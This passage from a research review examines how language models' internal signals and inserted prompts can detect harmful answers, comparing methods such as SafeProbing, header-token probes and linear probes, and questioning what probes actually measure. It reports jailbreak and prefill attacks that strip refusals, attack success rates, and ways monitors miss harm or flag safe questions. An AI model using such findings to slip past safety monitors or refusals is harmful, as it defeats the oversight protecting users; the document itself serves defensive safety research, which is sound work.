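A score that crosses the threshold therefore means that the disclaimer was much less surprising than it would be after ordinary harmless text. The model may still have been unlikely to write it.

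SafeProbing runs this check at a random 20% of the token positions in an answer. If the loss falls below 2.0 at any of them, the software ends the answer and returns a fixed refusal. Despite its name, the method uses the model's output probabilities rather than a linear probe on its hidden states.

For the original models, the losses on harmful and harmless answers overlap, so Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of each model to widen the gap. They used 600 labelled answers from a safety dataset and another 300 harmless examples, 100 of them refusals. For this step they computed the loss over the whole disclaimer and converted it to a value between 0 and 1:

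f(L) = 2 / (1 + e^(βL))

A loss of 0 gives a value of 1, and a very large loss gives 0. With β = 0.5, the setting for Qwen2.5, a loss of 2 gives 0.54 and a loss of 8 gives 0.04. Training pushed this value towards 1 for harmful answers and 0 for harmless ones.

The fine-tuned copy only scores the answer while the original model writes it, which protects the quality of the answers. But the fine-tuned copy is a safety classifier built from the same model, and its score does not show what the original model would have said. The version without fine-tuning is better evidence of that.

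### How much the original model contributes

Zhao and colleagues compared the two versions on Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The table shows each version's average defense success rate (%) against three attacks and the number of safe but alarming-sounding XSTest questions it refused.

| Scoring model and threshold | Qwen: defense success | Qwen: safe questions refused | Mistral: defense success | Mistral: safe questions refused |
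|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1.0 | 75.1 | 10 | 69.5 | 2 |
| Original, 1.5 | 84.7 | 15 | 80.4 | 4 |
| Original, 2.0 | 90.3 | 23 | 87.4 | 17 |
| Original, 2.5 | 93.1 | 38 | 93.1 | 51 |
| Fine-tuned, 2.0 | 93.1 | 18 | 97.8 | 11 |

With no defence, the averages are about 18% for Qwen and 11% for Mistral, so most of the protection is available without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning mainly reduces false alarms. The original Qwen model needs a threshold of 2.5 to match the fine-tuned version's 93.1%, and it then refuses about twice as many safe questions.

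The original Mistral does strikingly well for a model with weak safety training. Without a defence, it gave safe outputs to only 44.4% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 99.6% for Qwen. The signal evidently does not depend on strong safety training. It may come partly from ordinary knowledge of which texts tend to carry legal warnings, and a model could have that knowledge without any tendency to refuse.

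The results are weaker for an attack that disguises the request and has the model reconstruct it. On a separate set of harmful requests, the original versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and GLM-4 9B defended against it 48% to 55% of the time. Fine-tuning raised this to 61% to 75%. Against the other three attacks in that test, the original models defended successfully at least 89% of the time.

### Checking during the answer and after it

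In Qwen, the timing of the check matters more than the fine-tuning. Against one automated attack, even the fine-tuned copy raised defense success only from 26.7% to 28.8% when it checked the finished answer, while the original model reached 95.0% by checking during the answer. Timing made less difference in Mistral, where the fine-tuned copy reached 86.9% with one check at the end and 99.0% with checks along the way.

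Two answers that Zhao and colleagues print with their losses suggest why. In one, about identity theft, the loss was 4.37 after the introduction. It dropped to between 0.07 and 0.23 during the harmful details, then rose to 5.29 after a closing paragraph about prevention, so a single check at the end would have missed this answer.

The other answer is a tutorial on breaking into databases. The loss was 0.37 and 0.62 at two of its harmful steps, but 5.91 at the final step, which told the reader to add a warning about legality. Late disclaimers inspired SafeProbing, yet in this example the signal was weak right after a passage about a disclaimer. It may have been weak because "this" in the added phrase refers to whatever the model has just written, and advice to include a legal warning isn't illegal.

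These examples fit poorly with Zhao and colleagues' claim that awareness of harm persists throughout the answer, because the signal measured this way varies with the content of the latest passage. The model may still encode the harm of the whole answer, but the appended phrase does not reveal it. Taking the lowest loss over many checks avoids this problem for harmful answers, but it also gives harmless answers more chances to trigger a false alarm.

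Frequent checks also slow generation. Checking 20% of positions made Qwen 48% slower, compared with 30% for self-examination. Checking only 5% made it 12% slower, and the fine-tuned version still defended successfully against 81.5% to 93.3% of prompts across the three attacks.

### How much depends on the phrase

The loss is hard to interpret as a degree of recognition because it changes so much with the disclaimer's wording. Zhao and colleagues measured four disclaimers on harmful answers that the same attack produced from the original Qwen model. The table summarises the lowest loss in each answer and gives the typical token probability corresponding to the mean loss.

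| Phrase after "Note that this is" | Mean loss | Typical probability | Median loss | Range of the middle 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| illegal and unethical | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.11–1.41 |
| against the law | 2.28 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 1.37–3.26 |
| unethical and dangerous | 2.97 | 0.05 | 2.97 | 2.02–3.88 |
| not allowed and harmful | 4.39 | 0.01 | 4.41 | 3.76–4.96 |

"Illegal" and "against the law" mean practically the same thing, but the model's typical probability is more than five times as high for the phrase containing "illegal". At a threshold of 2.0, a detector using "against the law" would miss more than half of these answers, and one using "not allowed and harmful" would miss over 90%. The answers are the same in every row, so the model's recognition of harm cannot have changed between rows. The phrases differ in how natural they sound, and "illegal and unethical" is a stock expression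 in disclaimers.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that "illegal and unethical" detects harm best, but their comparison includes no harmless answers. A phrase with a higher loss overall could separate harmful from harmless answers just as well with a higher threshold. For their chosen phrase, they report a mean loss between 3.70 and 5.93 on harmless outputs, and between 0.71 and 1.74 under attack, in three models that accept images. This is good evidence that the phrase's loss tracks something related to harm, but whether it does so better than the alternatives is untested.

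### Restarting the model's turn

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) interrupted the model without mentioning harm, by inserting the assistant header partway through an answer as if the model's turn were starting again. Qi and colleagues found that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, so a model that has got past them rarely refuses later. The header puts the model back at the point where it learned to refuse, with the harmful text already in its context.

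They built two defences on this idea. In the *rethinking* variant, the software copies the conversation at regular intervals, for instance every 100 tokens. It inserts the header into the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software ends the answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the main answer continues. This requires no training or access to hidden states.

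The *linear-probe* variant inserts the header but generates no text after it. It applies a logistic-regression probe of the kind described earlier to the hidden state of one header token at one layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this is the word "assistant" at layer 15. If the probe classifies the state as harmful, the software stops the answer. Zhang and colleagues trained one probe for each model and used it unchanged in all their tests.

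### Results on long prefills

Zhang and colleagues needed long harmful texts to test the defences deep into an answer, but safety-trained models rarely write them. They therefore fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests and collected its answers to four benchmarks. The answers averaged over 3,500 tokens. They then used the beginning of each answer as a prefill for other models. A prefill of just 25 tokens cut refusals on one benchmark from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but its refusal rate fell below 25% with 100 tokens.

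With 500-token prefills, Gemma 2 9B on its own refused at most 1.3% of the time on any of the four benchmarks. A version fine-tuned to refuse partway through harmful answers refused 47% to 61% of the time. Rethinking raised the original model's refusal rate to between 79% and 94%, self-examination to between 95% and 99%, and the linear probe to at least 99.7%. With the probe, the refusal rate stayed close to 100% in all nine open models at every prefill depth up to 2,500 tokens.

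Outside researchers cannot access Claude Sonnet 4's hidden states, so Zhang and colleagues tested only rethinking on it. They imitated the header by adding an extra assistant turn after the prefill. This restored the refusal rate to at least 90% at all depths up to 2,500 tokens, which is some evidence that the effect extends to large commercial models.

Rethinking resembles self-examination in that the model decides afresh how to respond, because the header makes the harmful text look like part of an earlier turn. A refusal at that point shows that the model declines to continue when it has a natural opportunity to stop, but not that a tendency to refuse was already active and suppressed while it was writing the previous sentence.

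### Results on jailbreaks

Zhang and colleagues also tested four automated jailbreaks, checking each answer every 25 tokens. The table gives average attack success rates, in percent, on 50 harmful requests. Granite Guardian is a separate safety classifier from IBM.

| Model | No defence | Rethinking | Linear probe | Self-examination | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
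| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.5 | 19.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.0 | 31.5 | 5.0 | 62.5 | 0.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 98.0 | 60.0 | 2.0 | 35.0 | 0.0 |

Rethinking works well in the Llama models and poorly in Ministral, where most attacks still succeed. Rethinking can only bring out a refusal the model is inclined to give. The linear probe works almost equally well in all five models, so the hidden states at the header must differ between harmful and harmless answers even when the model would not refuse.

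Zhang and colleagues describe the probe as matching the best external classifiers. This is roughly right, though Granite Guardian did better in four of the five models. On a second benchmark of 100 requests, the average attack success rate was about 5% with the probe and about 1.5% with Granite Guardian. The probe did better on harmless questions. In Gemma 2, it flagged 0.4% of safe XSTest questions (Granite Guardian flagged 8.6%) and at most 1.8% of answers on any of seven standard benchmarks of mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

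The 0.4% figure seems to count only the probe's own flags. Gemma 2 itself refuses 14% of the safe XSTest questions, and those refusals would remain if the probe were added, so the combined system would be no less restrictive than Gemma 2 alone.

The probe also needs little time and memory. The software already stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a *key-value cache* during generation, so a check only processes the few header tokens. Zhang and colleagues measured about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes of extra memory per check, regardless of the answer's length. A separate classifier of similar size, which must read the whole text, took nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes for a 10,000-token answer.

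### After fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model for a new purpose, which can erode its safety training even when the new data are harmless. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B and Llama 2 7B on ordinary instructions and, separately, on harmful answers, then reused the probes they had trained on the original models. With 100-token prefills, the probe still flagged over 99% of cases in Gemma 2 after 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning. After harmful fine-tuning, it flagged about 90% in Gemma 2 and nearly 100% in Llama 2.

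The results for jailbreaks are less reassuring. An attack that evolves its prompts automatically succeeded 2% of the time against the original Gemma 2 with the probe. This rose to 34% after 100 steps of harmless fine-tuning and 50% after 500. Harmful fine-tuning raised the rate less, to a peak of 20%. In Llama 2, the rates never exceeded 14%. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the signal persists after fine-tuning is therefore sound for prefills but too strong for jailbreaks on Gemma 2.

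Part of the increase may be an artefact of the scoring. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever no check triggered a refusal, whether or not the answer was harmful. A fine-tuned model that misunderstood the jailbreak and wrote something harmless would therefore count as a success. They also tried switching off the fine-tuned weights while processing the header. This lowered the 50% to 38%, but it doubled the success rate of optimised suffixes at the same stage, from 18% to 36%.

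### Which token to read

Zhang and colleagues claim that inserted header tokens carry a much clearer harm signal than the last token the model has written. They trained separate probes on the two kinds of token, using readings taken every 25 tokens from the first 500 tokens of 30,000 answers, which gave 600,000 training examples. On answers kept out of training, the header probes exceeded 99.5% accuracy in every model family and consistently beat the last-token probes.

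A harm signal is likely to be easier to detect at the inserted header token than at the last token of an unfinished answer. That last token might be a comma, a digit or half a word, and its hidden state contains a lot of information about the token and what should follow it. This variation makes a harm signal harder to detect. The header token is the same every time, so any difference between two readings must come from the text before it.

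The header being the same every time can't fully explain its stronger signal. An inserted newline is also the same every time, and in Llama 3.1 8B it gave a weaker signal than tokens from the header. The header has a special role because it comes just before the model begins its response, which is where safety training has taught it to refuse. In one Gemma 2 example, Zhang and colleagues found that several internal features linked to refusal were almost inactive throughout the harmful text and became active at the inserted header.

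That example leaves unclear whether the probe detects harm or an approaching refusal, since an inserted header recreates much the same position as the end of the prompt. The Ministral results make it unlikely that the probe simply predicts a refusal, because it caught nearly all the attacks even though rethinking often produced no refusal. The probe could still be detecting a tendency to refuse that was too weak to affect the output, or some other property of the text.

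The comparison also uses a weak baseline for ordinary response tokens, because the last-token probe reads a single token at a single layer. Practical monitors can combine readings from many tokens. Suppose a harmful token scores one standard deviation higher than a harmless one, on average. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen harmful token then outscores a randomly chosen harmless one about 76% of the time. Averaging 25 independent tokens would shrink the noise by a factor of five and raise this to more than 99.9%. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller, but averaging can still turn a weak signal at each token into a good one over a passage. Chua and colleagues, for example, found clear differences after averaging over the first 32 tokens of each answer.

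A monitor of this kind also needs no extra tokens, whereas the header probe has to insert and process some at every check. Zhang and colleagues have shown that the header is a better place to take a single reading, but not that probing there outperforms a well-trained monitor that reads the whole answer.

### Where the training examples came from

The probe's near-perfect accuracy also depends on the examples used to train it. In the main text, Zhang and colleagues state that they took harmful and harmless answers from two public collections, WildChat and WildJailbreak. In the appendix, they write that only the harmless answers came from those collections, 11,000 from each, and that all 11,000 harmful answers came from a jailbroken GPT model.

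If the appendix is correct, the probe could have reached high accuracy without detecting harm. The paper's examples of the GPT model's writing begin with "Absolutely", promise an exhaustive guide and continue in long numbered steps. A probe that learned to detect this style would correctly classify most of the training examples and most of the held-out ones, which came from the same sources. It would also do well on the prefill tests, because the training texts, according to the appendix, came from the same jailbroken model that wrote the prefills.

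The comparison between header and last-token probes has the same weakness. Both kinds of probe were trained on the same examples, so the header probes' advantage is real, but it could come partly from picking up style.

Style cannot easily explain all of the probe's results. In the jailbreak tests, the attacked models wrote their own answers, and on the 50-request benchmark the probe still detected an average of at least 95% of attacks on each of the five models. But those answers may also have been step-by-step guides, whereas most of the harmless benchmarks consist of maths problems, code and factual questions. XSTest is a harder test of whether alarming vocabulary misleads the probe, but it does not specifically test long instructions in the style of the harmful training texts.

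Rethinking avoids the problem because it uses no training examples, so its results on prefills are more reliable evidence that the header brings out a response to harm. The probe was not tested on a control set of long, harmless guides by the same jailbroken GPT model, on subjects such as repairing a bicycle or baking bread. If it flagged many of them, much of its accuracy on the prefills would come from detecting style.

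## Does a probe read what the model has recognised, or only what the text says?

A probe can be highly accurate without detecting anything the model has recognised. Zhang and colleagues' header probe may have partly learned the writing style of the model that supplied its harmful examples. Chua and colleagues computed their harmfulness direction from answers that differ in topic as well as in harm. Several tests can expose such problems, but researchers have run most of them on requests and only a few on answers.

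### What an accurate probe could be reading

A probe could correctly flag an answer that explains how to make a poison for any of three reasons. The model may represent the content as harmful. Or its hidden states may only encode the words, as any language model's would, and the probe may have learned that words like "toxin" usually appear in the examples labelled harmful. Or the probe may have learned a quirk of its dataset, for instance that the harmful answers are numbered lists and the harmless ones are casual chat. These explanations can all be partly true of the same probe, but they lead to different predictions.

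| Explanation | Test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The probe learned a quirk of its dataset | Try examples from new sources, or pairs that differ only in harm | Accuracy falls sharply |
| The hidden states encode the wording | Give the same text to a word-counting classifier or to another model | The other reader does about as well |
| The model represents the content as harmful | Change the signal while the model runs | The model's assessment of the content changes |

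*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, shows why the last test is needed. In one experiment, researchers trained models on data where a linguistic property was useless for the task because it had the same value in every example. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' hidden states. In another, removing a property that probes could read accurately did not necessarily make the model much worse at its task. Belinkov concludes that probing can show how easily a property can be extracted, but not whether the model uses it.

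### Control tasks

A flexible enough probe can also learn a task by itself, with little help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their probes labelled each word in a sentence as a noun, verb or other part of speech, using hidden states from an early language model called ELMo. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Those labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label. They then defined

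selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network's accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo because the network could learn almost any labelling.

This is a reason to be cautious about large probes for harm. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 83% to 99% on three benchmarks and concludes that the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B already contain safety information in linearly separable form. But its probes have 12.6 million parameters, about 3,000 times as many as a linear probe on one of the model's hidden states, so their accuracy alone does not show that a linear probe would succeed.

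Control tasks are harder to apply to harm than to parts of speech. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. A probe can score well on a word-level control task by memorising each word's label, because the same words recur in the test data, but a whole answer usually appears only once. If a researcher shuffled the labels on a set of answers, even a probe that memorised every training example would score about 50% on new ones. A probe trained on the real labels would then look highly selective even if it were only detecting numbered lists, because shuffling cannot reveal a quirk that the training and test examples share.

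Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, adapted the idea to difference-of-means directions. Most of the work concerns whether models register that they are being tested, but it also covers the harmful and harmless instructions that Arditi and colleagues used to find the refusal direction. Noël kept the examples and the method but scrambled the labels that define the direction, then scored the resulting direction at its best layer. The real direction beat the scrambled ones by at least two standard deviations in only 3 of 11 combinations of model and concept.

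The likely reason is that the two sets of texts differ so much that many directions separate them. Noël measured the separation with *AUROC*, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the harmful and harmless instructions, a classifier that only counted words reached 0.993, and instruction length alone gave 0.799. The real refusal direction scored close to 1, so it had little room to beat the control. The direction is still meaningful, because removing it stops models from refusing, but its ability to separate the two sets adds little evidence.

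### False Sense of Security

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, ran the most direct tests of whether probes for harmful requests learn harm or wording. They used instruction-tuned Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to separate requests in a harmful dataset from those in a harmless one, using the final-layer hidden state of each request's last token.

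Accuracy was above 98% on held-out requests from the same two datasets. The researchers then trained probes on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, together with one of two harmful datasets, and tested them on three datasets not used in training. The table shows the range of accuracy, in percent, across seven models.

| Harmful training data | Same datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
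|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100.0 | 79.2–87.6 | 10.5–30.5 | 12.1–43.4 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4 | 89.0–95.2 | 0.0–7.5 | 0.4–15.2 |

The probes missed most of the new harmful requests, and some missed nearly all. Neither the choice of layer nor the type of classifier made much difference. Even probes on the first layer, where the model has done little processing, reached 94% to 98% on familiar datasets. Safety training did not consistently help. Wang and colleagues describe instruction-tuned models as slightly better on new data than their base models, but their figures show this for only one of the three pairs.

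Their next test used a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, without the language model. It scored between 84% and 100% on the familiar datasets, and usually above 95%. High accuracy on these datasets therefore cannot show that a probe has found anything deeper than word patterns, though this does not prove that the probes use the same cues as the classifier.

To identify the cues, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful terms in each request with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure. A request about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. They then had GPT-4o paraphrase these cleaned requests. The table gives the accuracy of probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless set. Classifying a cleaned request as harmless counts as correct.

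| Dataset | Version of the requests | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Original | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| | Cleaned | 24.4 | 20.6 | 26.4 |
| | Cleaned and paraphrased | 82.7 | 96.0 | 99.8 |
| HarmBench | Original | 98.6 | 99.3 | 99.5 |
| | Cleaned | 24.5 | 21.0 | 36.5 |
| | Cleaned and paraphrased | 90.5 | 98.0 | 100.0 |

The probes flagged most of the cleaned requests as harmful, even though they were no longer harmful, but stopped flagging them when the phrasing changed. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe XSTest questions, which contain alarming words. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes mainly learned instructional phrasing and trigger words.

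### How far the result goes

These experiments show convincingly that a probe can score 99% by learning phrasing, but they are weaker evidence about what hidden states contain. AdvBench consists largely of commands to do something illegal, while Alpaca consists of everyday tasks, so a probe can separate the two by phrasing or by harm, and nothing in the training data favours harm. In the paraphrasing test, Wang and colleagues used harmless requests in both their original and new phrasing, but harmful requests only in their original phrasing. If the probes still flagged harmful requests in new phrasing, they would be responding to harm as well as phrasing.

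The near-zero accuracies may also exaggerate how much information the probes lost. Suppose a probe flags any score above 0, and harmful requests from a new dataset score around −1 while harmless ones score around −5. The probe misses every harmful request, but it still scores them all above the harmless ones, so a lower threshold would separate the two groups. Accuracy at the original threshold can be just as low when the probe cannot separate them at all.

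*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found that a probe threshold that caught 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench. The same probes still ranked those toxic prompts above harmless but alarming ones with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.84, where chance is 0.5.

Other probes transfer much better. *Before the Last Token* (2026) reports that probes on the last token of the request detected 99.2% to 99.8% of AdvBench and 96.2% to 100% of HarmBench, neither of which was in their training data. Probes evidently do not have to fail on plain harmful requests. But these probes were not reliable detectors of harm either, because they missed many requests inside jailbreak templates and raised false alarms on XSTest.

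Wang and colleagues infer that the models understand harm but that the probes fail to extract this understanding. When they asked three of the models to classify requests, accuracy was at least 96.5% on AdvBench and HarmBench and at least 99.8% on the harmless datasets. Their inference is plausible, but they report no such results for the cleaned requests, where a model that relied on phrasing would also have failed.

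If the models can judge harm when asked, asking them first might improve a probe. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tests this by instructing the model to classify the input before the probe reads its hidden state. This made harmful and harmless inputs easier to separate across datasets. Most of the benefit remained when the instruction named a different criterion or used meaningless labels, so it does not seem to come from prompting the model to think about harm.

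### Matching the words

A better way to rule out trigger words is to use harmful and harmless examples that share them. XSTest does this with pairs such as a question about killing a Python process and one about killing a person, which can't be told apart by counting the word "kill". Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest and tested each on types of question left out of its training. The best text-only classifier, which used short sequences of characters, reached an AUROC of 0.728, while the probes reached 0.878 to 0.931.

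The probes' advantage was smaller on OR-Bench, where they scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text-only classifier scored 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but also 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The probes had evidently learned something beyond individual words, but part of what they learned was how harmful a prompt sounds.

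These probes were on base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions and refuse requests. Probes trained on the chat versions did only slightly better, with AUROC gains of 0.016 to 0.052. Most of the signal therefore exists without safety training. This makes it more likely that the hidden states encode what a request means, as they encode its topic or tone, than that they contain a special harm signal connected to refusal.

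In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) found that many public safety datasets can be labelled from the words alone, so they took matching much further. They had Claude rewrite harmful requests from 31 public sources and write a harmless version of each that kept as many words as possible. In one pair, a question about printing passable banknotes became one about printing stage money. The dataset has over a million examples, and the median pair differs by seven words.

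Even after this process, the harmful and harmless texts differed in wording. "Never" had appeared only on the harmful side in 13,896 more pairs than it did only on the harmless side, and editing reduced that gap to 7,377. However, Wu and Wei found that probe error fell as models grew, in all five model families and on all six of their datasets, which include requests inside jailbreak templates. The texts were the same for every model, so the improvement must come from what larger models compute from them. This is hard to explain if the probes only count words. But a larger model would probably also encode topic, tone and truth more clearly, so the improvement does not show that the model treats the content as harmful.

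### Another model reading the same answer

These tests used requests. When a probe is tested on answers, comparing it with a text-only classifier is fair only if the classifier sees all the text that could affect the probe's hidden state, including the answer so far. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies a model's decision whether to intervene, probes were only modestly better than a word-counting classifier before the model reasoned, but much better afterwards. However, the classifier apparently read only the prompt, while the hidden states could also reflect the written reasoning. The result shows that reasoning added information, but all of that information may have been in the text.

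*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) uses a stricter design to test whether hidden states predict later events in a story. It gives a separate model from Google the story up to exactly the point where the probe is applied, and fits the same kind of classifier to each model's representations. If the probe predicts better, that shows only an advantage over the Google model, because a better model might extract the same information from the text.

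The comparison is especially useful for jailbroken answers. A model's hidden states depend only on the tokens so far. If the model is given the same request and partial answer as input, it computes the same hidden states as it did while writing the answer, apart from tiny numerical differences. A probe therefore cannot detect whether the model is writing the answer or reading it. A probe on the model that wrote the answer could still have an advantage if that model interprets the text unusually well, or if its hidden states reveal what it is about to write. The second possibility matters most when a monitor tries to predict harm from a harmless beginning.

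Two earlier results come close to this test. Phute and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 judged Llama 2's answers slightly more accurately than its own, and Zhang and colleagues found that Granite Guardian caught more jailbreaks than the header probe in four of five models. In both cases a separate model did well from the text alone, so accurate detection does not require access to anything internal to the model that wrote the answer.

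Neither comparison isolates the effect of reading the internal states of the model that wrote the answer, because GPT-3.5 gave verbal judgements and Granite Guardian had its own safety training. A cleaner experiment would record jailbroken answers, feed them to the model that wrote them and to another model of similar size, and train the same kind of probe on each model's internal states. Equal accuracy would suggest that the probe detects harm that any capable model would encode when reading the text. No published study seems to have run this control on jailbroken answers.

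### Tests of the evidence from answers

The header probe has been tested most broadly on new data. It was accurate across several jailbreaks and benchmarks, which makes it less likely that it relies on a simple quirk of its training data. But neither Zhang and colleagues nor Chua and colleagues tested their methods on harmful and harmless answers matched in style and topic. He and colleagues used matched pairs of requests, but not of answers.

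SafeProbing without fine-tuning uses no trained classifier, so it can't pick up quirks from one's training set. But its score may still reflect wording and genre as much as harm.

A dataset like Wu and Wei's, but for answers, would contain pairs of long answers that match in topic, structure and vocabulary and differ only in whether they would help someone cause harm. These pairs are hard to write because the harm in a long answer may depend on a few quantities or steps. If a probe could separate the harmful answers from the harmless ones on topics absent from its training data, dataset quirks would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers could then change the signal the probe reads partway through an answer and ask the model whether the text could cause harm, as Zhao, Huang and colleagues did for requests with the reply inversion task.

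### "Knows" and "aware"

In a modest sense of the word, a model "knows" that a text is harmful if it can use that information for several purposes, such as answering a question about the text, adding a warning or declining to continue. The tests that interrupt an answer are better evidence of this than a probe, because the model itself produces the verdict. A probe is a classifier that the researcher trains to turn the hidden state into a verdict, and the model may have no equivalent step. The two methods can give very different results. In Wang and colleagues' tests, some probes detected almost none of AdvBench from the hidden states of models that judged it almost perfectly when asked.

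Chua and colleagues claim that a jailbroken model "knows what it is producing". A verdict the model gives when prompted is not enough to support this claim, because the information must be available to the model while it writes. Decoding the information from the hidden states shows that it is present at that moment, but not that any later step of the computation can use it.

"Awareness" is a stronger claim still. Zhao, Wang and colleagues use the word for something that persists throughout a jailbroken answer while the model's tendency to continue fluently suppresses it. To support this, researchers would need to show that one signal lasts through the answer, that it pushes the model towards refusing and that something else counteracts it. In everyday use the word also suggests conscious experience, which neither probing nor steering measures. In *Before the Word*, a study of how small models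 represent names, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) separates an activation state (the "vehicle") from what it means (its "content") and reports findings only about the state. Most probe results on harm likewise support claims only about activation states.

### Why a detector can work anyway

A probe that reads the text accurately is enough for a developer who wants to stop harmful answers, because the harmful material is in the text whether or not the model recognises it. Running a probe takes much less compute than running a second language model, but counting words takes even less, so a probe is worth using only if it beats a word-counting classifier on the same answers.

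Dataset quirks are a much more serious problem for a detector, because harmful answers in real use may lack them. A probe that has learned to flag numbered instructions will miss harmful content written as a story and stop harmless recipes. For a developer, testing the probe on data from other sources, with matched harmless examples, matters more than settling what the model has recognised.

Whether the signal reflects recognition or only wording matters in practice when a developer wants to use it to change the model's behaviour, for instance by training the model to refuse whenever the signal rises. If the signal only reflects the wording and doesn't affect what the model writes, strengthening it may have no effect on refusals.

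## Why does recognition not lead to refusal, and can training connect them?

The best-supported explanation is that safety training mostly teaches a model how to begin its answer. If the answer begins some other way, the model's general tendency to continue a text usually outweighs the harm signal. Further training can make models refuse far more often in this situation, but it is unclear whether the harm signal causes the new refusals.

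### Safety training mostly changes the opening

Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models. They ran both versions on the same harmful answers and measured how far the next-token probabilities differed at each position:

KL = Σ p_chat(w) × log[p_chat(w) / p_base(w)]

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary, and the result is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every token. This *KL divergence* was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Many tokens into a harmful answer, the chat models still behaved much like their base models.

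Changing the first words of its answers is enough to make a model look safe. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests in a benchmark, but to only 2.1% when its answer started with "I apologize, but I cannot", because it had learned from ordinary text how to continue a refusal. The usual training methods also give models little practice at refusing partway through an answer. People rarely write example answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, and a model that always refuses at once never produces a harmful opening for the training to penalise.

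In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) propose a mathematical reason for this. Training on a refusal adjusts each correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. This factor is 0.98 for a surprising first word with p = 0.02, but only 0.01 for a later word with p = 0.99. They prove that training barely changes the later positions if the base model is already nearly certain of those tokens.

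Real models are less certain than the theorem requires. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5, where the adjustment is still half its maximum. Lyu and colleagues use these measurements to support a weaker version of their assumption. The later adjustments may also largely cancel out if the model's probabilities already match the way refusals usually continue. This explanation of the measured shallowness is still a conjecture.

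### Later text can override the first decision

Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that hidden states at the last template token cluster by whether the model is about to refuse, which suggests that the decision forms before the answer begins. A prefill can override that decision without changing those states, because the prefill comes after that token.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) measured how a short affirmative prefill affects refusal. Qwen2.5 1.5B refused all 100 harmful requests without the prefill, but only 3 with it. A probe on the last token of the prompt, which comes before the prefill, gave the requests that the model now answered an average harm score of 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. The prefill could not have weakened this signal, so the model failed to refuse even though the signal was strong. The results were similar in three other models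 of 1.7 to 3.8 billion parameters.

The signal seems to have some influence on refusal. With a weaker prefill, the model refused 41 of 70 requests and answered 29. Refused requests had a higher harm score than answered ones in 63% to 72% of pairwise comparisons, depending on the layer. The sample is small, and the requests differed in topic and severity.

### Does the refusal signal come too late?

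Chua and colleagues argue that the refusal signal in jailbroken answers comes too late. They cite Qi and colleagues for this explanation but did not test it. Kwon came closer to a test by adding the harmfulness direction to different parts of a stretch that covered the prefill and the next 18 tokens. Adding it over the first half, which included the prefill and about seven generated tokens, produced refusals 42% of the time, compared with 41% over the whole stretch and only 6% over the second half at double strength.

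These results fit the idea that a late signal has little effect, although "late" here means after about seven tokens (words or pieces of words). The results also depend on changing the prefill's hidden states. When Kwon added the direction only to the generated tokens, the model refused at most 3% of the time.

Part of the effect comes from disturbing the model in any direction. In a related run, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 48% of the time. The 24 random directions averaged 14% but ranged from 0% to 60%, so at least one produced refusals more often than the harmfulness direction.

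Inserting the assistant header restored refusals even after thousands of tokens of harmful text, so being far into the text cannot alone explain why the model fails to refuse. Without the header, the model is usually in the middle of an ordinary passage, where a refusal is an unlikely continuation.

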